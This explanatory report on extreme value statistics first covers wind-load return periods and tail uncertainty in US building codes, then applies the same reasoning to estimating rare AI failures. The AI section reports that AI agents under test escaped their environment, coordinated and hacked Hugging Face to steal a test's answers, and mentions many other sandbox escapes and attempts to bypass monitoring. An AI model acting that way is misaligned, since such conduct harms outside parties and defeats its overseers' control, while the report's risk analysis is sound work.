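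The strongest wind seldom hits a building from the direction in which the building is most vulnerable, so the code multiplies the calculated load by a directionality factor, which is 0.85 in the Dallas example. Studies in the early 1980s had suggested that buildings were less reliable against wind than against gravity loads such as snow and furniture, and engineers had argued about this ever since. Using a directionality factor from newer wind tunnel research, McAllister and colleagues found that, outside hurricane regions, buildings were about equally reliable against both. The buildings were no stronger than before, so at least part of the apparent shortfall came from the earlier assumptions.

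The targets are inputs to the analysis. NIST's history lists three ways to set them: examine older designs that people have found acceptable, seek agreement within the profession, or let a legislature or regulator decide. The US group relied heavily on existing practice when it calibrated its factors. *Target Reliability*, from the international Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), takes a more explicitly economic approach. It uses cost-benefit analysis to set targets that depend on the consequences of failure and the relative cost of making a structure safer.

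Engineers could calibrate to existing practice because they had millions of buildings to learn from, and few had collapsed. The 700-year period is roughly what the older factor of 1.6 already implied, so it reflects that practice more than a discovery about wind. The later reliability analysis found it adequate.

### Margins for other owners and shorter periods

The code sets a minimum, and some owners need more. FM, a large property insurer, requires certain parts of the buildings it insures, mainly roofs and cladding, to withstand 2.3 times the 50-year load (an importance factor of 1.15 times a safety factor of 2.0). Zhou and Fong put the return period of the equivalent wind at about 8,800 years. That figure somewhat overstates the difference from the code, because FM's safety factor must also cover weak materials, which ASCE 7 leaves to the separate resistance factor. According to SPRI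 (2024), a roofing industry association, the 2024 version of the rule starts from a 100-year map and keeps the factor of 2.0. The 100-year load is about 1.14 times the 50-year load, so the requirement is nearly the same.

Davis (2021), an engineer at FM, explains that building codes focus first on saving lives, while the company wants to keep its clients in business. A storm that peels off a factory roof may hurt nobody, but rain can then ruin the equipment and stop production for months. By FM's own figures, losses in an extreme wind are four to six times higher at sites whose design and installation fall short of the company's standards.

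Regulators can also require longer return periods. ASCE's *Wind Hazard Maps for Long Return Periods* notes that certain liquefied natural gas facilities must be designed for a wind with at most a 0.5% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, which is a 10,000-year wind.

A building under construction can be designed for a lower wind speed because it stands unfinished for only a short time. A wind speed with a return period of about 70 years has a 7% chance of being exceeded in five years, the same chance that the 700-year speed has over 50 years. Zhou and Fong calculate that this 70-year speed is 0.82 times the 700-year speed. ASCE 37, the standard for loads during construction, uses a more conservative factor of 0.9. S.K. Ghosh Associates' *Wind Loads on Temporary Structures* gives the full set of speed factors. The table converts them into return periods for an ordinary building away from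 hurricanes, using Peterka and Shahid's relation.

| Length of construction | Factor on wind speed | Load compared with the finished building | Approximate return period (years) | Chance of exceedance over the longest period allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than six weeks | 0.75 | 56% | 30 | 0.4% |
| Six weeks to one year | 0.80 | 64% | 55 | 1.8% |
| One to two years | 0.85 | 72% | 105 | 1.9% |
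| Two to five years | 0.90 | 81% | 200 | 2.5% |

All of these chances are well below 7%. The calculation assumes that strong winds are equally likely throughout the year, so a six-week job in the storm season would face a higher risk than the table shows.

Some engineers borrow these factors for concert stages, tents and grandstands, which also stand for only a few weeks. Guglielmo warns against treating such structures like construction sites, because crowds gather in and around them. A short exposure makes a strong gust less likely, but it doesn't reduce the number of people a collapse would injure. However, crews can follow the weather and take a stage down in time. S.K. Ghosh Associates note that this works only if engineers set in advance the wind speed at which the crew must act, and make sure there are enough people, equipment and time to dismantle the structure safely.

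## How far beyond the record can the tail be trusted?

The 700-year gusts on the US maps depend on an assumption that weather records can hardly test: that the tail shape parameter ξ is zero. To see how much depends on it, take a second invented station, with a location of 60 mph and a scale of 7 mph, and change only the shape. For any shape other than zero, the return level is

x = μ + (σ/ξ) × {[−ln(1 − 1/T)]^(−ξ) − 1}

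which approaches the Gumbel formula as ξ approaches zero.

| Return period (years) | Bounded tail, ξ = −0.1 (mph) | Gumbel tail, ξ = 0 (mph) | Heavy tail, ξ = +0.1 (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| 10 | 74 | 76 | 78 |
| 50 | 83 | 87 | 93 |
| 700 | 94 | 106 | 125 |
| 3,000 | 99 | 116 | 146 |
| 10,000 | 102 | 124 | 166 |
| 100,000 | 108 | 141 | 211 |

The three tails are practically identical in an ordinary year, and their 10-year gusts lie within 4 mph of each other, but their 700-year gusts differ by up to 31 mph. Because load grows with the square of speed, a building designed for the heavy tail would have to withstand nearly 1.8 times the load of one designed for the bounded tail. A 130 mph gust would occur about once in 1,000 years with the heavy tail, once in 22,000 years with the Gumbel tail, and never with the bounded tail, whose upper limit is 130 mph.

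The extrapolation ratio measures how far an estimate reaches past the data. It is the exposure of interest divided by the exposure observed. For a station with 40 years of records, the ratio is 1.25 for the 50-year gust, 17.5 for the 700-year gust and 250 for the 10,000-year gust.

### How well a record determines the shape

An analyst can estimate the shape from the data instead of assuming it, but the estimate is imprecise. Simiu and Heckert, in *Extreme Wind Distribution Tails* (1995), used a method whose standard error, for shapes near zero, is 1/√k, where k is the number of independent events above the threshold. For a shape of 0.1 to be two standard errors from zero, the standard error must be 0.05, which requires 400 events. They cite simulations in which about ten events per year gave the best results, and at that rate it takes 40 years to collect 400 events.

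The station records averaged 18.5 years, or roughly 185 events at 10 per year. With that many events, the standard error of the shape estimate is about 0.07, so a station with a true shape of zero could easily produce an estimate of −0.1 or +0.1. A lower threshold would supply more events but bias the estimate.

### Does wind speed have an upper limit?

Wind engineers have disagreed about the shape of the tail for decades. The 1972 US standard assumed a heavy tail. A 1976 study co-written by Simiu concluded that the Gumbel distribution was more appropriate, but Simiu and Heckert later argued for a bounded tail, partly because wind speeds must have some upper limit and the Gumbel distribution has none. They also pointed out that the Gumbel model implied implausibly high failure probabilities for structures sensitive to wind.

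Simiu and Heckert used daily wind records, each covering 15 to 26 years, from 44 US stations that mature hurricanes do not reach. To reduce dependence between readings, they kept about one value every four days. They then estimated the tail's shape parameter at up to 25 different thresholds for each station. The estimates fluctuated with the threshold, but most were negative. The average over all stations, weighted toward the more precise estimates, was around −0.2 or −0.25. Estimates from annual maxima at 115 stations, some with more than 50 years of data, were also mostly negative.

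The sign of the shape parameter was more stable than its size. When the two authors fitted a distribution to whole samples from the 44 stations, using one value about every eight days, a shared shape parameter of roughly −0.08 fitted best. They acknowledged that they could not estimate the shape parameter reliably and that return levels were even harder to estimate, which they tentatively attributed to the short records.

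Their example from Denver shows what is at stake. (The speeds are averages over the time a mile of air takes to pass, so they are lower than 3-second gusts.) A Gumbel fit to 27 years of annual maxima gave a 50-year wind of 62 mph. With the load factor of 1.3 then in the standard, a building would have to withstand 71 mph, and under the Gumbel model a wind of that speed returns about every 500 years. They called this "alarmingly short", if taken at face value. With a shape of −0.2 and a 50-year wind of 60 mph, the corresponding speed was 68 mph. They put the upper limit of the wind at 65 mph, so the building would never meet its design load. (Their formula, with the inputs they list, actually gives a limit of about 70 mph and a return period of some two million years, which makes little practical difference.)

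Denver's buildings were in less danger than the 500-year figure suggests, because the standard set the 50-year wind there at 80 mph, almost six standard errors above the estimate from the data. Under the Gumbel model, this higher speed raised the return period of the wind a building had to withstand from 500 years to about 80,000. The choice of map speed therefore added far more safety there than the nominal load factor did.

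Twenty years later, Pintar and colleagues fixed the shape at zero for the maps that US engineers now use, because the shape is hard to estimate precisely and a Gumbel tail is the accepted standard in wind engineering. They also made maps with shapes of −0.05 and −0.1 and, as a check, estimated the shape from the data at each station. The fitted shape was negative for thunderstorms in 84% of cases and for other winds in 76%. The 50-year winds calculated with these fitted shapes were slightly lower than on the Gumbel map in most places, and their standard errors were more than 20% larger. The group concluded that the Gumbel tail is conservative, meaning it tends to give higher wind speeds than the alternatives.

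Assuming a Gumbel tail seems reasonable for a building code. If the true tail is bounded, owners pay for some strength they don't need. But the Gumbel tail is cautious only compared with bounded tails, and if the true tail is heavy, the mapped speeds would be too low.

At a few stations the data do point to a heavy tail, including the station between Atlanta and Birmingham with its single gust of nearly 100 mph. When Pintar and colleagues estimated the shape there from the data, they got +0.307 for non-thunderstorm winds, and the model fitted far better. That shape would give the invented station a 700-year gust of more than 200 mph. It is hard to believe that one reading should have so much influence. Fixing the shape at zero prevents this, but it would also suppress a genuine warning. With one such gust in the record, nobody can tell whether it was a very rare event from a thin tail or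 a fairly ordinary one from a heavy tail.

### Bias from short records

Short records can also bias estimates in one direction. In *When Climate Datasets Are Too Short* (2025), Patel and Schneider studied this using daily rainfall and temperature on a simulated planet covered by ocean. Climate on such a planet depends only on distance from the equator, so they could join data from separate places into a single record of nearly 13,000 years for each latitude. They cut each record into short pieces, fitted a generalized extreme value distribution to each piece, and compared the results with those from the full record.

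For rainfall at about 40 degrees latitude, the estimates of the 1,000-year daily total varied widely:

| Length of each record (years) | Extrapolation ratio | Width of the middle half of the estimates (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 28.6 |
| 30 | 33 | 12.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.8 |

The ten-year records also gave totals that were too low on the whole. The bias was small with 30-year records, but the total from any single record of 30 or even 50 years could still be wrong by about 20% in either direction.

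Adding more short records reduced the scatter but not the bias. Even with hundreds of ten-year records, the median estimate was too low. Many short-lived stations are therefore a poor substitute for a few long-lived ones, which supports Pintar and colleagues' decision to exclude stations with less than 15 years of service.

The direction of the bias depends on the shape of the tail. If a process has an upper limit, a short record is unlikely to contain values close to it, so the limit appears lower than it is. Temperature behaves this way nearly everywhere. In a more realistic climate model, estimates of the 100-year temperature from short records were up to 1.5°C too low. Heavy tails can produce the opposite error, because an occasional huge value in a short record makes the tail look even heavier.

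Patel and Schneider did not study wind, but their result bears on the dispute over whether wind speeds have an upper limit. Records of 15 to 26 years are short enough for this bias to matter, so it may explain some of the negative shape parameters that wind engineers have found. It probably doesn't explain all of them, since the bias of Simiu and Heckert's method was about −0.05 in simulations they cite, much smaller in magnitude than their average estimate of −0.2 or lower.

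Fixing the shape avoids most of this problem, since Patel and Schneider found that the bias in return levels comes mainly from the bias in the shape. But if the fixed shape is wrong, fitting the data will no longer correct it. Patel and Schneider suggest trying a range of plausible shapes instead of relying on one best fit. The alternative maps by Pintar and colleagues make this possible for bounded tails, but the group made no map with a fixed heavy tail.

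### What the published standard errors cover

For mapped winds outside hurricane regions, the commentary to ASCE 7-22 gives standard errors of approximately 7 to 9 mph for the 700-year gust, 9 to 11 mph for the 3,000-year gust, 10 to 13 mph for the 10,000-year gust and 13 to 16 mph for the 100,000-year gust. The longest return periods are for engineers examining extreme scenarios, such as a building on the verge of collapse.

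These errors look surprisingly small. The 100,000-year gust is more than 140 times rarer than the 700-year gust, yet its standard error is less than twice as large. This is because Pintar and colleagues fixed the shape at zero at every station, measured how far the station estimates scatter around the smoothed map, and added the uncertainty of the smoothed surface itself.

If the assumed tail were wrong and the true shape were +0.1 everywhere, the 700-year estimates would be too low at every station, and the map would be too low as well. The stations would still lie about as close to the map as before. The standard error therefore measures only the uncertainty that remains if the Gumbel family is right.

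At the second invented station, changing the shape from zero to +0.1 raises the 700-year gust by 19 mph, more than twice the published standard error, and the 10,000-year gust by about 41 mph, more than three times the standard error. A shape of −0.1 lowers the two gusts by 12 and 22 mph. These figures somewhat exaggerate the effect, because an analyst who assumed a different shape would also refit the location and scale to the same data, bringing the curves closer together.

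ASCE reports that nobody carried out a formal uncertainty study for the hurricane winds on the maps, but it expects their errors at return periods beyond about 1,000 years to be comparable to those elsewhere. The hurricane simulation makes some allowance for its own errors by adding a random error to the calculated wind speeds. This raises the 100-year wind by a few percent and the rarer winds by around 10%, because the storms pushed above a given high speed outnumber the stronger storms pushed below it. The allowance covers errors in calculating the wind field of a given storm, so it wouldn't correct a mistake about how often intense storms occur.

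### Designing for a changing climate

All these estimates assume stationarity. If the climate is changing, even a perfectly measured tail will gradually go out of date, and a wind speed no longer has a single return period. A gust with an annual chance of 1 in 700 when a building is new may have an annual chance of 1 in 400 50 years later.

Hintermaier and Lin estimated how climate change would affect extreme hurricane winds in 881 counties along the US Gulf and Atlantic coasts and further inland. They used simulated hurricanes for the climates of 1984 to 2015 and 2070 to 2100, the latter under a scenario with high greenhouse gas emissions. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to each period, with the shape parameter restricted to zero or below, and interpolated the parameters for the years between. Under that scenario, the 50-year wind speed rises between 2000 and 2050 by an average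 of 4.6% across all counties and 10% in coastal counties. It rises by 25 to 40% in many places on the Gulf and South Atlantic coasts.

They propose setting design speeds by the lifetime exceedance probability, an approach they take from Xu and colleagues (2020). If pᵢ is the chance that the wind exceeds the design speed in year i, the chance of at least one exceedance over n years is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

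This is the lifetime formula from the first section when the chance is the same every year. When the chance varies from year to year, the designer looks for the speed at which P equals the current target, about 7% over 50 years for an ordinary building.

Suppose the location at the second invented station rises steadily by 5 mph over 50 years, while the Gumbel shape and scale stay the same. A building designed for today's 700-year gust of 106 mph then has a 9.9% chance of facing a stronger gust within those 50 years, instead of 6.9%. Raising the design speed by 2.6 mph brings the chance back to 6.9%. But in the building's last years, the annual chance of a gust above the new speed would be about 1 in 500. Keeping the annual chance at or below 1 in 700 throughout would require raising the design speed by the full 5 mph.

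Hintermaier and Lin made the same comparison for actual counties. To keep the lifetime risk at its present target, coastal design speeds would have to rise by an average of 6 to 15%, which means 12 to 32% more wind pressure, depending on the type of building, when it was built and how long it stands. To keep the annual risk within its present limit even in the worst year, speeds would have to rise by 11 to 25%. If the design speeds stay as they are, between 71 and 89% of coastal counties will miss the lifetime target. In up to 54% of them, a category III building would be no safer than the code intends a category I building to be.

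These projections are much less certain than the present-day maps. Climate researchers disagree about whether hurricanes will become more frequent, and the study uses only one emissions scenario. For the Northeast, one earlier study projected that design speeds would rise by 30 to 40%, while another projected 0 to 15%. Hintermaier and Lin also simulated only 1,000 to 1,500 years for each climate, so they had to extrapolate to estimate the 3,000-year wind. In a few counties, design speeds fell while those in neighbouring counties rose, which they attribute mainly to chance.

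The choice of method may matter less where the trend is mild. *Effects of Nonstationarity of Extreme Wind Speeds and Ground Snow Loads* compared several methods for Canada's building code and found that they gave similar results for the linear trends in its climate simulations.

The US standard will address the problem in Chapter 36, a new chapter planned for its 2028 edition. NIST's *Resilient Infrastructure and Future Hazard Impacts*, a project page updated in March 2026, explains that reliability methods based on past events do not adequately deal with changing hazards. NIST is leading the proposals for wind and plans to combine trends in past records with projections to estimate the winds over a new building's service life. The chapter seems likely to be optional, since NCSEA describes it as guidance for those who wish to design for these effects now. When Hintermaier and Lin wrote in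 2024, code writers had not yet decided whether to hold lifetime or annual risk constant.

DASMA's *ASCE 7 is blowing in the wind* (2025), an article by a trade association of door manufacturers, gives December 31, 2027 as the planned publication date of the new edition of ASCE 7. DASMA expects the new edition to raise design pressures for doors by 30 to 50%, and in some cases more, if the current proposals pass. The increase would come from the factors that convert wind speed into pressure, not from the wind speed maps. It is about as large as the 39% increase in the 700-year load that a heavy tail would cause at the second invented station.

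## What record of AI failures is there, and what can a few incidents support?

Wind engineers disagree about the far tail, but they have decades of wind speed readings from fixed places. Nobody has such a record for AI failures. To use the same statistics, an analyst needs a measure of exposure in place of years, a measure of severity in place of wind speed, and an equivalent of the weather station.

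### Exposure, severity and the equivalent of a station

Exposure is the easiest to translate, since developers can count queries, miles or hours of operation. Broadwater (2026) counts individual answers in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*. Broadwater sends a language model the same prompt many times and treats each answer as an independent trial. The chance of failure is fixed for a given model, prompt and temperature, a setting that controls how much the answers vary.

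The closest equivalent of a weather station is therefore one model in one use at fixed settings. Pooling a coding agent's failures with a medical chatbot's would be like pooling gusts from Miami and Des Moines. Even within one use, queries are less uniform than years, because a request for a recipe and a request to reconfigure a hospital network each count as one query. A single cause, such as a server fault, may also affect several answers, and Broadwater warns that uncertainty estimates may then be too optimistic.

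Severity is harder to measure. Some failures have a natural scale, such as money lost, people injured or records leaked. For the rest, analysts usually grade the harm by level. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* describes a system in which a language model rates every incident in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, in 13 categories of harm. Each category has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic.

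Such a scale helps to sort incidents, but it is of little use for extreme value theory, which requires measuring how much one event exceeds another. The five levels only rank events. The scale also has a highest level, so once a record contains one catastrophic event, its maximum can't rise, even if the next event is a thousand times worse. And because the scale rates single incidents, it leaves out harms that build up across many events, such as lost jobs.

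An analyst also has to decide what counts as one event. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that around 1,200 agents found a message board the agents were using, and that 700 joined the attack. This was one event, because the agents acted together and for the same reason. Recording it as 700 failures would repeat the mistake of counting every gust in a storm. The number of agents is part of the event's size.

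### What the incident databases contain

The AI Incident Database is probably the best-known public record of AI failures. Booth (2026) describes it in *TIME* as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports. In September 2026, its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed number 1697 as the newest entry.

New entries are arriving faster. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 108 from November 2025 to January 2026, 109 from February to April, and 148 from May to July.

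This is weak evidence that failures are becoming more common. Of the 25 entries about political influence in the May to July batch, 14 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had searched the local press and worked backwards after seeing reports of AI-generated media around an election there. Other entries in the batch describe much older events, including a wrongful arrest in 2021. Atherton warns readers not to use such clusters to measure how often harm occurs, since they partly reflect what someone chose to research.

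The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, compiles its own list of AI incidents and hazards from news articles. In September 2026 the list had about 17,000 entries, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Both collections draw on the same events in the world, so most of the difference must come from how they define and find incidents. The OECD also observes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

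Narrower collections have the same weakness. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists published reports of cyberattacks in which attackers used AI, or probably did. It has 5 for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to November 17. Only 57 of the 289 attacks have reports from two or more independent publishers. According to the site, its counts show what people noticed and wrote up, which isn't the same as what happened.

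A wind station records every gust above about 30 mph, but the press has no fixed threshold for reporting AI failures. The first lawyer to file AI-invented citations made headlines around the world, while the hundredth probably got a paragraph in a legal newsletter. The incident databases also lack any measure of exposure, or how much AI is used. Booth reports that incident reports rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but if use more than doubled each year in that period, the rate of reported failures per query fell.

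Public databases also contain very few failures from before a system's release. These made up 2% of the incidents in an older version of MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*. In September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from internal testing and real use, including escapes from test environments and attempts to bypass monitoring. Most were not known to have caused harm. Some came from tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave, so they don't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The companies' records are still the richest on AI near misses, but outsiders mostly can't see them.

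### Reporting duties

New laws could supply the fixed threshold that the databases lack and an obligation to report everything above it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires developers of the most powerful models to report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a portal on its California Cybersecurity Integration Center page. Members of the public can also use the portal.

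The statute, reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, exempts these reports from California's public records law. Outsiders will get an annual summary of anonymised and aggregated information. The first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Fitting the tail of a distribution requires the size of each event, which the summary may not include.

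The threshold for reporting is also high. A Cal OES official told state lawmakers in August 2026 that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to Mission Local, the law requires reports of a limited set of incidents outside evaluations, such as dangerously deceptive behaviour, injury or death. At the same hearing, the lawmaker Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

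Public information about the attack comes from OpenAI and from outside investigators to whom it gave access. They examined 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. This gap in the record resembles the one at Cedar Rapids, where the wind station lost power at the height of the storm.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy to build on. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws with incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). In November 2026, California's government proposed expanding its own reporting rules. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

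Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to document and report serious incidents, and it has applied since August 2025. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and for disruption of critical infrastructure. But an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). Even then the record will be partial, judging by the older MIT tracker, where only 35% of incidents involved a system that the Act would class as high-risk.

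### How far AI developers have to extrapolate

US wind engineers use 15 to 50 years of data to estimate a 700-year gust, an extrapolation ratio of 14 to 47. If a company tests a chatbot on 100,000 queries and then releases it as a service that answers a billion queries a day, the ratio is 10,000 for the first day and 3.65 million for the first year.

To see what such ratios do, assume for a moment that each answer has a severity on a continuous scale. Take the level that events exceed about once in the whole record. The level that they exceed once in an exposure m times as long lies further out by

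(m^ξ − 1)/ξ

multiples of the tail's scale at that point. For a Gumbel tail this becomes ln m. The table gives the distance for the three shapes that produced such different 700-year gusts at the second invented station.

| What the analyst wants to know | Extrapolation ratio | Bounded tail, ξ = −0.1 | Gumbel tail, ξ = 0 | Heavy tail, ξ = +0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700-year gust from 50 years of data | 14 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
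| 700-year gust from 15 years of data | 47 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Worst answer in a day from 100,000 queries | 10,000 | 6.0 | 9.2 | 15.1 |
| Worst answer in a year from 100,000 queries | 3.65 million | 7.8 | 15.1 | 35.3 |

With 15 years of wind data, choosing the wrong shape parameter changes the distance by about a fifth. For the chatbot's first year, the distance is more than four times as large with the heavy tail as with the bounded one. A shape parameter of 0.1 gives a tail so close to the Gumbel that distinguishing them takes decades of records from a wind station.

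Wind engineers have to wait a year for each year of data, but AI developers can collect data faster by running more test queries. If a company ran 100 million test queries instead of 100,000, the ratio would fall to 10 for the first day, which is better than for wind, and to 3,650 for the first year. The larger test helps only if its queries resemble those that users will send.

### What a clean record proves

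Often the test produces no failures at all, so there is no tail to fit. It still provides some information. If each query fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean queries in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If a test of 100,000 queries produces no failures, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 33,000. This limit comes from what statisticians call the rule of three, which divides three by the number of queries. If the true rate were any higher, the test would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one failure. At a billion queries a day, the limit still allows up to 30,000 failures a day, and the test can't distinguish that from none.

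A few recorded failures raise the lower end of the range of plausible failure rates. If the true rate were beyond one of the limits in this table, the chance of a record at least this extreme would be less than 1 in 20.

| Failures in n queries | Lowest plausible rate | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0/n |
| 1 | 0.05/n | 4.7/n |
| 3 | 0.8/n | 7.8/n |
| 10 | 5.4/n | 17/n |

The highest plausible failure rate is about 90 times the lowest after one failure, and about three times the lowest after ten. Ten incidents are therefore enough for a rough estimate of the rate, provided that somebody has counted the exposure and that the incidents are independent.

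For severe failures, people want much lower rates. Suppose society will tolerate one failure of a given kind every 50 years from the service that answers a billion queries a day. The service would answer about 1.8 × 10¹³ queries in that time, so the tolerable rate is 5.5 failures per 10¹⁴ queries. By the rule of three, it would take about 150 years of use without such a failure to show that the service meets this rate. Showing that it meets the 700-year standard for ordinary buildings would take 2,100 years.

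*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examined the same problem in systems such as aircraft flight controls, for which a typical target is fewer than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000.

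They also examined whether using several versions of a program could reduce the testing needed. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, and a failure requires two versions to go wrong at once. Multiplying the small failure probabilities to get a tiny one is valid only if the versions fail independently. Experiments had already found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and showing that particular versions fail independently at such low rates would take as much testing as before. The same objection applies to an AI system guarded by a second AI system, particularly if both learned from similar data.

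Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record implies for the future. Start by treating all failure rates as equally plausible. After a period t₀ without failure, the chance of getting through a further period t is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has worked for a year has an even chance of working for another year. For an extrapolation ratio of m, the chance is 1/(1 + m). The chatbot with 100,000 clean test queries would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through its first day without a failure.

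That figure depends on the starting assumption, and a developer may have good reason to start with a more favourable one, such as a mathematical proof that the program cannot crash. But then most of the confidence comes from the proof, and the 100,000 queries add little. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could quantify the quality of a design or development process precisely enough to fill the gap.

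A confidence level of 95% may also be too low for catastrophic failures. Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions*, argue that a cautious decision-maker should assume the worst if the estimate turns out to be wrong. A 5% chance of being wrong then matters far more than an estimated failure probability of one in a million. They suggest making the chance of error about as small as the probability being estimated. The number of failure-free trials needed to bound a failure probability p grows only with the logarithm of the inverse of the chance of error. Reducing that chance from 5% to one in a million therefore raises the number of trials from 3/p to 13.8/p, less than five times as many.

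### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have some of the best exposure records among AI systems, since their operators know how far each car has driven and US rules require them to report crashes. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, calculated how many miles such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a figure that again comes from the rule of three. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires nearly 100 deaths.

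Waymo's robotaxis had driven 127 million miles without a person at the wheel by September 2025. Human drivers would average between one and two deaths over that distance, so the record was too short to show whether Waymo's death rate was lower.

Less severe crashes are more common and can support firmer conclusions. Kusano and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at Waymo, compared the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. Crashes with suspected serious injuries were about 85% less frequent, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. The reduction is clear, but Waymo had too few of these crashes for a precise estimate.

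A lower rate of ordinary collisions suggests that fatal crashes are rarer by a similar proportion if the same mistakes cause both. But some of the robotaxi incidents in Atherton's list look like mistakes that few human drivers would make, and a low rate of ordinary collisions is not much evidence about failures of this kind. In April 2026 a Waymo car reportedly entered a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept into a waterway, and others reportedly drove into closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California.

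### Estimating crashes from near misses

Traffic researchers can estimate safety from events that are more common than crashes. Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The Extreme Value Theory Approach to Safety Estimation*, studied right-angle collisions at 12 intersections with traffic lights. They observed each intersection for eight hours and measured the time between one vehicle leaving the spot where two paths cross and the next vehicle reaching it. A gap of three seconds is harmless, half a second is a near miss, and zero is a collision.

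The researchers fitted an extreme value distribution to the shortest gaps, as wind engineers do with the strongest gusts, and extended it to a gap of zero. This gave an expected number of crashes without using any crash data. At 7 of the 12 intersections, the estimate fell within the confidence interval of the recorded crash count.

The result is mixed, but respectable for eight hours of observation. Extrapolating from eight hours to four years gives a ratio of about 4,400, far higher than for wind. The estimates were very imprecise. A simulation suggested that matching the precision of four years of crash counts would take three to six weeks of observation, which is still much better than waiting four years for people to get hurt.

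The approach works because the gap is a continuous measure of how close two vehicles came, with a collision at the end of the scale. It also assumes that the pattern in longer gaps continues all the way to a collision. Drivers who see a collision coming will brake or swerve, so very short gaps may be rarer than you would expect from the longer ones. Or the worst crashes may involve drunk or distracted drivers whose crashes aren't preceded by near misses at that intersection.

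AI companies have plenty of near misses, as the tens of thousands of cases under investigation show. But they usually lack a measure, like the gap, of how close each one came. If an agent tries to escape from its test environment and fails, nobody can say that it came within half a second of success. Counting attempts can reveal trends, but extending a tail requires a number for each attempt, so researchers who work with language models have turned to continuous risk scores.

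### Fitting a tail to the losses

When incidents have a natural scale, one can fit a tail to their severities directly, but the results for related risks are not encouraging. In *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2010) studied the number of people whose personal data was lost in each of many breaches. The probability that a breach exceeded a given size was roughly proportional to that size to the power −0.7. This corresponds to a tail shape parameter of about 1.4, which means a far heavier tail than any that wind engineers consider. A tail this heavy has an infinite mean, so the average loss per breach keeps growing as the record gets longer.

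Even with a somewhat lighter tail, the average of past losses can mislead. Suppose that every incident at a hypothetical AI service costs at least $10,000 and that losses follow a Pareto distribution with an extreme value shape parameter of 0.8. The true average loss is then $50,000. One incident in 100 costs more than $398,000, and these incidents account for 40% of all losses in the long run. A record of 100 incidents has a 37% chance of containing none of them. The average recorded loss would then be around $30,000, and the company would underestimate its risk by 40%.

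Cirillo and Taleb (2016) made this point about war in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts*. They analysed estimates of deaths in conflicts over the past 2,000 years. A war can't kill more people than the world's population, so the mean has to be finite, but this limit is so high that the data look as if there were none. They transformed the numbers to remove the limit, fitted a heavy tail, and converted the result back. For large conflicts, the mean they calculated was considerably higher than the average of the wars on record. They warn that the average of past events will usually be too low when the worst event has not yet happened. Banks have the same difficulty because they must hold capital against rare losses.

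The remedy of fitting a tail and calculating the mean from it works only if the fit is good. Ahn and colleagues tested how many observations a good fit takes. To estimate a probability p to within 10%, with 95% confidence, by counting how often the event occurs, one needs roughly 480/p observations, or 480 million for a one-in-a-million event. An analyst who knows in advance that the distribution is exponential has to estimate only its scale, which takes about 150,000 observations for the same event by their formula.

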